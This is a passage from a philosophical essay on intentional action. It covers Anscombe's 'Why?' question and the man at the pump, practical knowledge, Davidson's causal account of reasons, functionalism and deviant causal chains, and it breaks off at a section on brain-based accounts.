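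According to Anscombe, an answer gives a reason if it mentions something future, as when Anna says that she wanted to wake her flatmate, or puts the action in a certain light, as "out of friendship" does. An answer that mentions something past also gives a reason, provided that it involves an idea of good or harm. The standard example is "He killed my brother", and Anna could say "You broke mine". Her flatmate could dispute this reason for revenge by replying that he had done no such thing or that it was an accident. But if Anna said "The doorbell startled me", he could not dispute her answer by pointing out that the doorbell had done her no harm. Anscombe admits that the line between reasons and causes is not always sharp. If I put something down because someone told me to, we may hesitate over whether the order was my reason or just made me do it.

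She also sets a condition on answers about the future. A person who says he is doing one thing to make another happen cannot calmly agree that the second won't happen if he does the first. If Anna accepts that her flatmate is deaf and no noise could wake him, she has to give up the claim that she broke the cup to wake him.

Finally, Anna may say "No particular reason" or "I just thought I would". Anscombe counts these as answers that accept the question, and compares them with answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. But these answers do not always make sense. Wittgenstein notes that someone may whistle as he walks along without any further intention, but that we would find it odd if he left the house, came straight back in and said he had done it for no particular reason. Anscombe adds that we know what the words of such an answer mean but cannot understand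 the man who says them, and that the answer does not break a rule about which words can go together.

### Wittgenstein on reasons and causes

Wittgenstein had already distinguished two uses of "why" in the *Blue Book*, one that asks for a cause and one that asks for a motive. In a passage that McGinn quotes, he says that people confuse the two because we can know our own motives without guessing. This tempts us to return to the Cartesian picture and think of a motive as a cause that its owner sees from the inside. He compares giving a reason to giving the calculation that led to a result. If a pupil writes down 391 and her teacher asks why, she can answer that she multiplied 17 by 23. A physiologist who traced the movement of her pen to her nerves and muscles would be answering a different question, on which the pupil's word would have no special authority.

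So a reason is something the agent gives, while a cause is found by investigation. In lectures from the early 1930s, Wittgenstein even said that it makes no sense to speak of finding a reason by experiment. Detectives do investigate people's reasons, but they hope to discover something the suspect could have told them, unlike someone investigating the causes of a muscle spasm.

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein leaves the search for causes to natural science. He imagines scientists constructing a model of the mind, perhaps a very complicated one, that would explain what the mind does. If we are not concerned with causal connections, he says, the activities of the mind "lie open before us". Someone who accepts this contrast can therefore welcome any amount of research into inner workings and still deny that it answers the teacher's question.

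However, the comparison with a calculation does not show which reason a person acted on. The pupil might have copied 391 from her neighbour and worked out the multiplication only when the teacher asked. Her calculation would be correct, but it would not be how she arrived at the number. Similarly, a man can have a good reason for doing something but do it for another reason. Davidson argued that only a causal connection could distinguish the reason he acts on from one he merely has. This causal account has become the orthodox one, and *Two Orders of Things* presents Wittgenstein as firmly opposed to it.

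### The man at the pump

The pump example shows how the "Why?" question works when one action has many descriptions. In Anscombe's full version, the people in the house are party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. Someone has contaminated the water source with a slow poison, hoping that better men will take over when the chiefs die, and has told the man at the pump about the poison and the plan.

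Anscombe asks what the man is doing as his arm goes up and down, and points out that any true description of what is going on that has him as its subject would be an answer. He is pumping water, earning wages, wearing away the soles of his shoes and generating certain substances in his nerve fibres. His arm also casts a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face from one position, and the clicking of the pump beats out a noticeable rhythm.

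If we ask the man at the pump why he is generating those substances, he will say he had no idea he was. If he has not noticed the shadow, he will say the same about the face it makes. He probably hears the rhythm, but if we ask why he is beating it out, he can reply that the pump just makes that noise. He does not act intentionally under these descriptions. If he were varying his strokes to signal a friend, he would have an answer, and beating out the rhythm would be intentional.

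Other descriptions form a series. He is moving his arm up and down because he is operating the pump, operating the pump because he is filling the tank, and filling the tank because he is poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe labels these descriptions A to D. Each one after A gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and D gives his intention in all the others. She concludes that he is performing a single action under four descriptions. His pumping is also poisoning because the pipe leads to the tank and the water is poisoned, and nothing further needs to happen inside him to make it so.

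If we go on asking why, the man may say that he wants good men to govern the country. As he pumps, he would normally say that he is poisoning the chiefs *in order to* put good men in power, not "I am putting good men in power". McGinn explains that "in order to" marks where what the man is now doing ends and what he hopes to achieve by it begins. The boundary is not sharp, because it depends on how far people can take success for granted. Anscombe is describing an order among the man's reasons, which his answers bring out even if he never thought about it. She does not claim that he went through the series in his head beforehand.

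An ordinary workman might learn that the water he is pumping is poisoned, keep pumping, and say that he did not care about the poison because he was only doing his job. He knows that he is poisoning the household, but for Anscombe his answer does not make the poisoning intentional. She would call it voluntary, since he could have prevented it by stopping. A passer-by therefore cannot infer that he intends to poison the household merely because he knows about the poison. The workman may still be to blame, and may even be a murderer.

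Anscombe accepts that at some point only a man's own word can show what he intended, and that people can then argue about whether he is being honest. But she does not let him escape an accusation by describing what he did in a way that disowns the means he chose. If he poisons the chiefs so that better men will govern, he cannot say that he intended only the better government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* connects this with her contempt for the idea that a bomber could make the deaths of civilians "accidental" by directing his intention elsewhere. She blamed that idea on a Cartesian psychology, in which a private mental act settles what someone intends.

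Anscombe answers Nowell-Smith in the same way. Truman signed the paper to have the bombs dropped, which was meant to kill the inhabitants of two cities so that Japan would surrender. The killing was his means, so it is one of the descriptions under which he acted intentionally. He may also have hoped to save lives, but that further aim does not make the killing unintentional.

### Practical knowledge

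The man at the pump can say, without stopping to look, that he is filling the tank. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's remarks about how we know the position of our limbs, which Anscombe extended to what we do intentionally. In a 1954 letter, which McGinn reproduces, she wrote, "I know what I do as I know what I say."

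Anscombe rejects the objection that the man knows two different things, his intention without observation and the result by observation. The objection arises because the pipe may have burst, and he can find out whether water is reaching the tank only by looking. She replies that when things go as they should, what he would say he is doing is the same as what is happening, or in her formula, "I do what happens". She accepts that he uses his eyes to guide and check his work, but claims that he does not need them to say what the work is.

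Anscombe compares our statements of what we are doing intentionally to a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with his list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical at the end, but they have different uses. If the detective has written "butter" and there is only cheese in the basket, his record is wrong and he should correct it. If it is the shopper's list that says "butter", the mistake is in what he *did*, and he would not put it right by changing the word to "cheese".

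Philosophers often explain this by saying that the two lists have opposite directions of fit, because one list should match the basket and the basket should match the other list. Frost (2012) considers this idea hopeless. It treats thinking about what is the case and thinking about what to do as mirror images, and Frost argues that some asymmetries between them cannot be removed.

The example shows that statements of intention have a special role, but not that they express *knowledge*. If the basket contains only cheese, the shopper who says that he is buying butter seems simply wrong. Anscombe considers a man who directs a building project from a distance, and asks how he can know what is being built if the workers do not carry out his orders. Commentators disagree about what she concludes. Richter says that in her sense we know what we are doing even when something is going wrong and we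 are not getting it done. Ozaltun thinks it is a mistake to treat this knowledge as independent of what happens, because it is knowledge *of* what happens.

Ozaltun's reading is easier to reconcile with the formula "I do what happens". It also allows a reasonable explanation of how we come by the knowledge. McGinn compares it with the case of a pupil who sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and says "Now I can go on!" She is entitled to say this because she has learned algebra and has used such formulas before, not because she has observed how often she succeeds with such series. Similarly, the man at the pump is entitled to say that he is filling the tank, because he knows how to work a pump and the pump is in order. If the pipe has burst, he does not know that he is filling the tank, although he was entitled to think so.

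### The carbon copies

In Davidson's best-known objection, a man writes heavily on a stack of paper and carbon sheets to produce ten legible copies. He neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding. Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote Davidson's conclusion that, if the man is in fact producing ten legible copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally". If so, a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Kneer adds a more general objection in *Success and Knowledge in action*. While the man is still writing, nothing yet makes it true that he will succeed, so he cannot know that he is bringing about what he intends.

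Kneer's objection conflates "he is making ten copies" with "he will have made ten copies". An action can be in progress even if it is never completed. A woman can be crossing the road, and know that she is, even if a bus is about to stop her half-way.

This helps only partly with the copies. If the man means to check the bottom sheet and go over any faint letters, he can know that he is making ten copies just as the woman knows she is crossing the road. If he has only one attempt, it is more natural to say that he is *trying* to make ten, and that he will have made them if all goes well. Shepherd and Carter report that several of Anscombe's defenders therefore deny that he is intentionally producing ten copies. They have a point, because we would not say that someone intentionally rolled a six merely because he wanted one and got it. But the copier has some skill and a sensible method, and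 many speakers will agree with Davidson that he makes the copies intentionally.

Speaks mentions a more cautious claim from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, that whenever someone does something intentionally, there is *something* he does in the belief that he is doing it. The copier correctly believes that he is pressing hard on the paper, so the objection does not refute this claim. But we can no longer use the claim to identify which of a person's actions are intentional. Someone who flips a light switch may alert a burglar without meaning to, and he too does something in the belief that he is doing it, namely flipping the switch.

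Anscombe's text suggests a position between these. She says that people commonly fail to achieve what they would finally like, but that it must be rare for them to fail to do what they think they are doing "in its more immediate description". On this view, practical knowledge applies mainly to the descriptions near the start of the series, and becomes less secure as success depends more on luck. This seems right, but it means knowledge without observation cannot be a strict test for every description of an action.

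Speaks raises two further difficulties. The first is that when I fall over because I am dizzy, I may know without observation both that I am falling and why, but I do not fall intentionally. This is an objection to defining intentional action purely in terms of such knowledge, but not to Anscombe's full account, because "I was dizzy" gives a cause, not a reason. The second is that a man may deceive himself about why he acts and still act intentionally. Anscombe can say that the question "Why?" applies to him because he answers it with a reason, but she needs to say more about what makes his answer false.

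### Actions done for no reason

In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien objects to the "Why?" question itself. Some answers correct a mistake in a question instead of giving the questioner what she asked for. If someone asks why you stole the tarts and you say that you didn't steal them, you correct her false assumption, and her question has no true answer of the kind it asked for. O'Brien calls such a question unsound and suggests that it does not really apply to an action.

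She then considers someone who idly raises her hand and, asked why, truthfully says "No reason". Anscombe treats this like answering "None" to "How much money do you have?" But "None" gives an amount, zero, whereas "No reason" does not give a reason. The questioner wanted to know what recommended the action to the agent, and learns that nothing did. So the answer is a correction, like the one about the tarts. Since the woman raised her hand intentionally, the question "Why?" does not apply to every intentional action.

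Anscombe's defenders might say that the question applies if it brings out the agent's practical knowledge, as it does here, because the woman knows that she is raising her hand and that she has no further purpose. O'Brien replies that practical knowledge would then be the criterion, and the question would add nothing. They might also say that the question fits typical intentional actions. O'Brien grants this, but thinks it shows something about people rather than about action. Adults have complicated lives and sophisticated abilities, so they rarely act without a reason. This would also explain why we ask people for reasons for their beliefs and preferences, which are not actions.

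*Human action* (Aucouturier, 2022) discusses a passage in which Anscombe claims that we would have no concept of intentional action if the question "Why?" were never answered with a reason, though she did not claim that every intentional action has a reason. If people could only ever answer "I just am", there would be no special sense of "why" for them to accept or reject. Her argument resembles Wittgenstein's remark that some orders may be disobeyed, but not all. Anscombe compares "Why?" with the question "What does it say?", which we ask about a word or a sentence but not about mere chalk marks on a blackboard. We cannot first identify the words and then discover that they have meanings.

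O'Brien anticipates this reply. She allows that we may learn the concept by asking for reasons, but says that this does not make reasons a condition of each intentional action. She is right, and this refutes the simple test if "applies" means "has a true answer that gives a reason". But "No reason" still differs from "I wasn't aware I was doing that", because the woman who says "No reason" accepts that raising her hand was something she was doing and could have had a reason for. Practical knowledge cannot entirely replace the question "Why?", since we also know without observation that we jerked while falling asleep. Anscombe distinguishes the jerk from the raised hand by saying that only raising a hand is the sort of thing a person can have reasons for.

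O'Brien would mention other differences, such as control, know-how and a match between the movement and the agent's plan. The dispute then depends on whether we can explain these without mentioning reasons. I doubt that we can, since a plan, at least, normally consists of steps that someone takes for the sake of other steps. Still, O'Brien shows that idle actions need separate treatment, which Anscombe later gave them. In a 1982 paper, she said that idly stroking one's beard may be the act of a human being without being a "human action" in the full sense, because it is not under the command of reason.

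### Whether Anscombe has a theory of action

The objections so far treat Anscombe as if she were defining intentional action, which is how most philosophers have read her since the 1960s. According to Wiseman, they found three theses in the book that they thought she had not adequately argued for: that intentional action is more basic than the mental state of intending, that we know our bodily movements without observation, and that someone who signs an order, starts a bombing and blunts a pen does only one thing. An early reviewer complained that the book seemed hardly more than a first draft, and later philosophers set out to finish it.

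Wiseman argues that Anscombe was describing how we use the concept of intention, not proposing a theory of what actions are, so there was no theory to finish. On this reading, Anscombe begins with intentional action because the use of "Why?" is easiest to see there. Knowledge without observation is one of the conditions for asking that question, not a thesis about how the mind perceives the body. The series from A to D shows how one action can have several descriptions, without making any claim about when two events are identical. Anscombe later said that the statement that one action may have many descriptions "isn't a philosophical thesis at all".

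Other readers find a positive view of intention in Anscombe. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* mentions the suggestion that intention, for her, is a process like action itself. On this view, someone who intends to cross the road has already begun crossing it, so the intention cannot be a separate state that causes the crossing. McGinn accepts much of Wiseman's reading but thinks Anscombe goes beyond description when she argues that the concept of intention *must* include reasons and plans for the future. McGinn thinks Anscombe wanted to show that human beings are essentially rational. Wittgenstein would have resisted this, because he thought that people in very different circumstances might have had different concepts.

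I think McGinn is right about that argument and Wiseman is right about most of the rest. If so, Anscombe did not offer a definition, so the copier and the woman who idly raises her hand cannot refute one. These cases still matter, because a description of how we use a word can be inaccurate, and ordinary speakers are entitled to say so. It is also unclear how her description applies to some subjects. She attributes intentions to a cat stalking a bird, though the cat cannot answer the question "Why?", while a language model can produce an answer whether or not it has reasons.

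Wiseman's reading also limits what the book can show about inner workings, because it leaves the human sciences to find out what enables people to say straight off what they are doing. Anscombe's procedure does not require anyone to know this before calling an action intentional, so it supports rejecting claim (a), that attributions need a theory of inner workings. It does not by itself settle claim (b), because a neurologist could still show, as in Ian's case, that the man was wrong to say he was pumping.

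## The causal account of acting for a reason

Tom visits his aunt, who has been lonely. He wants to cheer her up, and he also wants to be included in the new will she is about to make. He believes a visit will help with both, but he goes only because of the will. When his sister asks why he went, he says he wanted to cheer their aunt up. This is a proper answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", and he did want to cheer her up and believe a visit would do it, but that desire and belief are not why he went.

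Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the difference lies in what caused Tom to go, which was his wish for the money and not his wish to cheer up his aunt. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013), in *Reasons, actions, and the will*, report that many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this consensus, and many philosophers now find the causal account obvious. Its supporters are called causalists.

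### The logical-connection argument

A. I. Melden gave one of the best-known arguments against causalism in *Free Action* (1961). It relies on David Hume's idea that a cause and its effect are separate things, so only experience can teach us which causes go with which effects. Nobody could work out from the idea of striking a match alone that a flame will follow. Tom's wish to visit his aunt seems different, because we cannot say which wish it is without mentioning the visit. And if he never did anything towards visiting her, although he easily could and had no reason not to, we would doubt that he wanted to. The wish and the visit seem to be logically connected, through the meanings of the words. Melden concluded that the wish cannot cause the visit.

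Melden gave another explanation of how reasons make actions intelligible. When a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, we explain this by saying that he is signalling. On Melden's view, we are redescribing the movement in a way that makes sense given the rules of the road and what the driver knows about them, rather than reporting an earlier event that made the arm go up.

Other considerations suggested that reasons are not causes. Causal claims seem to involve general laws, but "He paid because they threatened him" does not imply that he would pay again in the same circumstances. People also usually know their own reasons without observation or experiment, which was central to Wittgenstein's contrast between reasons and causes.

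### Davidson's reply

For Davidson, a *primary reason* for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty, a lasting taste or a passing whim, and the agent need not approve of it. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing.

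Davidson agrees with Anscombe that a reason supports an action only under some descriptions. Tom's attitudes give him a reason to visit his aunt but not to wear down his tyres on the way.

Tom therefore has two primary reasons for visiting his aunt, and each counts in favour of going. Davidson's challenge is to explain what makes one of them the reason he acted on. "He visited her and he wanted to cheer her up" is true, but "He visited her *because* he wanted to cheer her up" is false. Davidson thought that to turn the "and" into "because" we must at least add that the primary reason caused the action. He made the same point about Melden's driver, who might know that the rules of the road give him a reason to signal, and raise his arm at the right moment, but do it to wave to a friend.

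Davidson replied that the logical-connection argument confuses events with the ways we describe them. If A caused B, we can refer to A as "the cause of B". "The cause of B caused B" is then true because of what the words mean, but A still caused B. We often describe things by their causes or effects. Calling an injury a burn, for example, describes it by its cause, but heat still caused it. So his wish to visit his aunt may have caused his visit, even if "his wish to visit his aunt" and "his visit to his aunt" are connected in meaning.

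Davidson also thought that the connection of meaning is looser than Melden supposed. To call something soluble is to say what it would do in one test, being put in water, whereas Tom's wish for the money may also show itself in his feelings, and in behaviour it gives him no reason for, such as blushing when someone mentions the will.

Davidson had a similar reply about laws. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even though she cannot state a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. He accepted that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them, but the law may describe them in quite different terms from ours. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws that cover Tom's wish and his visit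 may likewise belong to neurology or physics.

Davidson saw no reason why people could not know what caused their own actions without evidence. He also pointed out that people can be wrong about their reasons, particularly when they have two and would rather have acted on one of them. Tom, for example, may sincerely believe that he went out of kindness and be mistaken.

These replies show only that reasons *could* be causes. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, points out that the argument that they *are* causes is an inference to the best explanation. If causation is the only good account of the difference between Tom's two reasons, we should accept it. The argument loses its force if another account explains the difference equally well.

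### Functionalism

Functionalists extend the causal idea from acting for a reason, the subject of Davidson's essay, to beliefs and desires themselves. On their view, a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role. For example, Tom's belief that his aunt is about to make a new will is a state of the kind that typically results from hearing her say so. Together with a wish for her money, it tends to make him visit her, and together with other beliefs, it tends to produce further beliefs, such as that his cousin will visit her too.

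This looks circular because it explains one belief by mentioning other beliefs and desires. The philosopher David Lewis showed how to avoid the circle. We first write down, as a theory T(belief, desire, …), what people commonly accept about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions affect one another. We then replace the mental terms in T with variables. Someone has beliefs and desires if there are states *x*, *y*, … such that T(*x*, *y*, …) is true, or nearly true, of them. The definition now mentions only what goes into the person, what they do, and how their inner states affect one another. Some functionalists would take the theory from scientific psychology instead of common opinion.

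The role of inner organisation is easier to see in a simpler case. Two identical flats have different heating controls. The first control has a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The second is a timer set for the hours when it is usually cold, and this winter it happens to switch the heating on and off at exactly the same moments as the first. Only the first contains anything that registers the temperature, and nobody could discover this just by recording when the radiators were warm. If we replaced the strip with an electronic sensor and a chip, the control would still register the temperature.

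Functionalists say the same about belief. If nothing in Tom plays the role of a belief about the will, he does not have that belief, however convincingly he talks about it. They therefore accept a version of claim (c), that having a belief consists in having certain inner workings, and so they also accept (b), that facts about those workings can overturn an attribution. But they think only the organisation of the workings matters, so silicon chips would do as well as neurons if they could sustain the same organisation. Functionalists therefore cannot settle whether a language model has beliefs just by noting that it runs on chips or that it talks as if it had them.

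How many kinds of system can fill the role then depends on how detailed it is. Few things other than people will satisfy the theory T if it includes everything psychologists know about human memory and attention, but many very different systems might if it includes only the rough connections that everyone knows.

Tom's case also requires the two wishes to be separate enough for one to cause the visit without the other. If a single state without separable parts were responsible for everything he did about his aunt, it might be false that only one wish caused the visit. Functionalists think it is an empirical question whether people are organised in the way everyday explanations assume.

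### The climber

In a 1973 essay, Davidson himself gave the most famous counterexample to the idea that an action done for a reason is simply one that a primary reason causes. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief give him a reason for letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he does not let the man fall intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

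Brewer says the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant in this case. The climber's belief and desire make his hand open because they frighten him, and it does not matter that they also give him a reason to let go. A thought about an avalanche might have had the same effect. Something similar could happen to Tom. Suppose thinking about the will agitates him so much that he misses his exit on the way to work and ends up outside his aunt's house. His wish for her money caused him to end up there, but he did not go there in order to get it.

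Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* distinguishes such cases from those in which the deviation comes after the agent has acted. A gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger but did not intentionally kill the man. The climber, by contrast, did not do anything intentionally when his grip loosened.

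Davidson said that the belief and desire must cause the action *in the right way*, but it is difficult to specify that way without relying on the idea of acting for a reason. One proposal is that events must follow the agent's plan. The philosopher David Armstrong required the causal chain to match, at least roughly, the steps in the agent's practical reasoning. This rules out the gunman's case, because he reasoned that the bullet would hit the man and it did not. But it may not rule out the climber's, because he might have formed a plan to let go, and the plan might be what unnerves him. Plans also omit many details. If a footballer shoots and the goalkeeper touches the ball on its way into the net, the footballer scores intentionally although he never planned the touch. Events rarely go exactly as planned, so we still need to know which departures from a plan matter.

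Alvin Goldman proposed to leave this question to neurophysiologists, who could discover how wants and beliefs normally cause actions. Keil replies that there is no natural distinction between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. Neurophysiologists would first need someone to tell them which cases were deviant. They might then find something unusual in the climber's motor system, as Alfred Mele has suggested, but they would find nothing wrong with the gunman, whose nerves and muscles worked perfectly.

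Other philosophers have tried to close the gap between the mental event and the movement, where things can go wrong. Myles Brand required the mental event to cause the beginning of the movement directly. According to Keil, this requirement excludes many clear cases of intentional action and does not solve the example of the pigs. Causalists cannot simply add that the agent must stay in control of what he is doing, because control is one of the things they hoped to explain in terms of causes.

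Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop more promisingly propose that the movement must depend on exactly what the agent intends. If the climber had intended to let go with only his left hand, or to count to three before letting go, he would have trembled and lost his grip in the same way. When someone lets go intentionally, such differences in intention change the movement. This fits Brewer's diagnosis. Keil sets the proposal aside because it goes beyond Davidson's theory, in which causation is a relation between two events however we describe them. A functionalist need not object, since she already thinks that organisation matters. But the condition may still be too weak. If a neurologist read the climber's intentions and used electrodes to move his hands to match, the movements would depend on his intentions in detail, but it would still be unclear whether the climber was the one letting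 go.

Keil's own answer starts from what the gunman would say afterwards, "I didn't mean to do it like that!" He had not thought about pigs before he fired, so his intention neither included nor excluded them. In the same way, there is no fact about whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder if Flaubert does not tell us. Once the gunman knows what happened, he can specify his intention in more detail, and a causal chain is deviant if it departs from this fuller version. Keil thinks this is a problem for causalists, since a judgement the gunman makes afterwards cannot have helped to cause the shot.

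Keil adds, however, that the gunman's answer must agree with what he would have said in advance if someone had warned him about the pigs. The gunman was already disposed to give that answer when he fired, so causalists can make some use of the proposal after all.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause an action, but he still held that reasons are causes. He thought that a complete statement of the conditions would be a strict law connecting beliefs and desires with actions, and that there are no such laws. His position is consistent, because the climber example shows that a primary reason can cause a movement without being the reason for which someone acts, not that someone can act for a reason that plays no part in causing what he does. Still, Davidson had asked his opponents to explain the "because" in "He went because of the will", and his own explanation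 relies on the phrase "in the right way", which he could not explain.

### Answers without causes

Kietzmann answers the challenge with Anscombe's account of practical knowledge, which is people's knowledge of what they are doing and why. The reason someone acts on is the one that is part of this knowledge. If Tom knows as he drives that he is going to see his aunt in order to get into the will, then that is the reason he acts on, and his wish to cheer her up is a reason he has but does not act on. This account works well if Tom is honest and clear-headed, but it does not help if he has persuaded himself that he is going out of kindness.

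Kietzmann combines it with a proposal by Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher who succeeded Wittgenstein at Cambridge. For von Wright, the reason someone acts on agrees with his understanding of himself and best fits his character and biography. Usually the same reason meets both conditions. But if Tom deceives himself, his understanding of himself supports kindness while his biography supports greed.

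Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, develops a fuller answer from Wittgenstein. He separates how we find out someone's reason from what makes it that person's reason. To find out, we look at what the person said and did at the time, what he says later, what has mattered to him before in similar circumstances, and what would be in character. Wittgenstein once imagined in a lecture that his student James Taylor pushed him into a river. Taylor says he was pointing at something, but someone else suggests he subconsciously hates Wittgenstein. If a church steeple was in view, and Taylor is truthful and has never shown any unfriendliness, we should accept that he was pointing. With Tom, we would want to know whether he visited his aunt the year before, when she was also unwell but had no plans to change her will.

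According to Queloz, something is a person's reason because of its place in the same pattern. It is the reason that outweighs the others from his own point of view, which depends on what he treats as a reason in practice and what he would say if asked. He need not have thought about it beforehand. If his conduct is too erratic to show a pattern, there may be no fact about which reason he acted on. Queloz also follows Wittgenstein in allowing that two explanations can be correct at once, even if one mentions love and the other hatred.

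Causalists have replied that the facts we use to draw a distinction may not be what the distinction consists in. In William Child's example, we can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and by how sustained it is, but the difference between the songs is that different birds produced them. Queloz answers that this shows only that Tom's two reasons *might* differ in their causal history, whereas Davidson needed to show that they must.

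This is a fair reply to Child, but much of the pattern seems to matter because it shows what makes a difference to Tom's behaviour. His sister would naturally ask whether he would have gone if their aunt had already signed the will. Megan Fritts has tried to answer Davidson with conditionals of this kind instead of causes. On her account, Tom goes because of the will if he would not have gone without it. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, objects that someone might have done the same thing anyway for another reason. In his example, he goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados, without thinking about the yogurt he also needs. If there had been no discount, he would have consulted his checklist, remembered the yogurt and gone anyway. The avocados were still his reason for going. Similarly, if the will had given him no reason to go, Tom might have remembered how lonely his aunt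 was and gone to cheer her up.

Capraru also objects to the idea that the reason someone acts on is always the one that makes most sense of the action, because people often act on poor reasons when they have better ones. Queloz partly avoids this objection by relying on the agent's own view of his reasons. But suppose Tom thinks that, all things considered, he ought to stay at home with his sick son, yet he drives to his aunt's for the money. He does not act on the reason he himself gives most weight. His long history of greed would help us understand what moved him, but causalists wanted an explanation of "what moved him" itself.

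Teleological accounts take purposes as basic instead. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that Tom acts on whichever reason gives the purpose of his action. They say that he drove to his aunt's in order to get into the will, and that we cannot reduce "in order to" to facts about causes. Carl Ginet relies on an intention that accompanies the action but need not have caused it. As Tom visits his aunt, he intends to get into the will by doing so. Causalists may complain that these accounts only restate the difference between the two reasons, but this gives them little advantage, since their own account relies on an unexplained "right way". Capraru, a causalist, accepts that Davidson's opponents have met his challenge.

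### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Capraru therefore proposes a new argument for causalism. People often do what they have reason to do, and if we know someone's reasons we can often predict what he will do. Tom's cousin, who has heard about the will, can predict on Friday that Tom will visit on Sunday. This is easy to explain if reasons cause actions. Otherwise, Capraru argues, it looks like a huge coincidence. His argument resembles the well-known argument in the philosophy of science that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

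An anti-causalist might say that there is no coincidence, because we decide what people's reasons are partly by looking at what they do. This may be true when we explain an action afterwards, but it does not explain the cousin's prediction. Wilson holds that it is a fundamental fact about agents that they would not even try to do something without some goal in view. Capraru replies that we must also explain why people would usually have acted differently if they had had strong reasons to do so. He imagines that after a bad night he eats a whole meringue pie he had meant to share with his guests, and that once he has slept he eats sensibly again. If sleep can restore a person's rationality, rationality is not a fundamental fact without an explanation.

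Sehon objects that the physical causes behind different goal-directed actions have nothing in common. Capraru answers that they may have something in common at the level of cognitive science. Natural selection also works through very different physical processes, and biologists do not conclude that adaptation lacks a causal explanation. Capraru's answer is close to a functionalist's, since the organisation could be the same where the physics is different. Capraru notes that functionalism would be in danger if causalism were false.

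Capraru does not claim to have refuted the other side. A common cause might produce both our reasons and our actions, though nobody has yet found one. Still, his argument strongly supports the claim that people's reasons generally help to cause what they do. It gives weaker support to his further claim that causation is what *makes* a reason the one someone acts on. He says that if causing an action and being the reason someone acts on always go together, the simplest explanation is that they are the same. But they do not always go together, since the climber's reason caused his hand to open without being a reason he acted on. Capraru recognises that his formula needs refining to exclude deviant causal chains, but he does not attempt this.

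### A modest notion of causal explanation

Queloz thinks both sides can be right, because there is a better argument for causalism than Davidson's challenge. The argument is that giving someone's reason explains why something happened, and only a causal explanation can do that, so explanations by reasons must be causal. He finds little in Wittgenstein to answer this argument, but thinks Wittgensteinians can accept its conclusion if they distinguish a narrow notion of causal explanation from a wide one.

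On the narrow notion, a causal explanation must more or less directly name the event that was the cause. The wide notion also covers explanations that mention a feature connected with the cause. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is a causal explanation in the wide sense. Fragility is not an event, and the cause was a blow, but the fragility explains why the blow broke the glass. Similarly, "Tom went because he believed that his aunt was making a new will" mentions a feature of Tom that explains why hearing her news led him to go to his car. Tom's reason is what he believed, that his aunt was making a new will, and Queloz agrees with Wittgenstein that this reason is not a cause. But the fact that Tom *believed* it can still be part of a causal explanation.

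Davidson, as Kietzmann interprets him, comes close to this position. Kietzmann distinguishes a causal relation, which holds between two events however we describe them, from a causal explanation, which depends on the description. On his reading, Davidson's slogan that reasons are causes is a claim about causal explanation. Tom's wish for the money explains his action in the way that a sugar cube's solubility explains why it dissolves in coffee. Davidson also held that in every such case some event, such as the onset of a belief, stands in a causal relation to the action. Kietzmann sees no reason to accept this apart from the causal account itself.

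The compromise removes much of the old disagreement, but it does not settle which reason Tom acted on. His belief that his aunt was lonely is also a feature of him, and it too could explain why he went to see her. Similarly, if a driver is both drunk and tired when he crashes, either could explain the crash, and we still want to know whether one of them did or both did. Queloz would identify Tom's reason by the pattern of his conduct, while a causalist would identify it by what actually led to the visit.

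The two answers differ most clearly if we change the story so that Tom is as kind as he is greedy, has often visited his aunt for both reasons, and does not know why he went this time. The pattern supports both explanations equally. On Queloz's view we can say that both are correct, or perhaps that there is no further fact to discover. Davidson could say that only one of Tom's wishes caused him to go that Sunday, even if nobody ever finds out which. People who wonder about their own motives often seem to think that there is a fact about what moved them.

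Davidson's challenge shows that a person may not have acted on a reason even if he has it, mentions it, and it would make good sense of what he did. It does not prove that reasons must be causes, because Davidson's opponents can explain the difference between Tom's two reasons in the original story, where Tom's conduct as a whole points to the will. The case for causes is strongest where neither the person's word nor the pattern of his conduct settles which reason he acted on.

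## Brain-based accounts of intentional action

If neither what Tom says nor his pattern of behavior can settle why he visited his aunt, perhaps evidence from his brain can. On brain-based accounts, neuroscientists should be able to find an intention in the brain and say when it begins.

### Libet's clock

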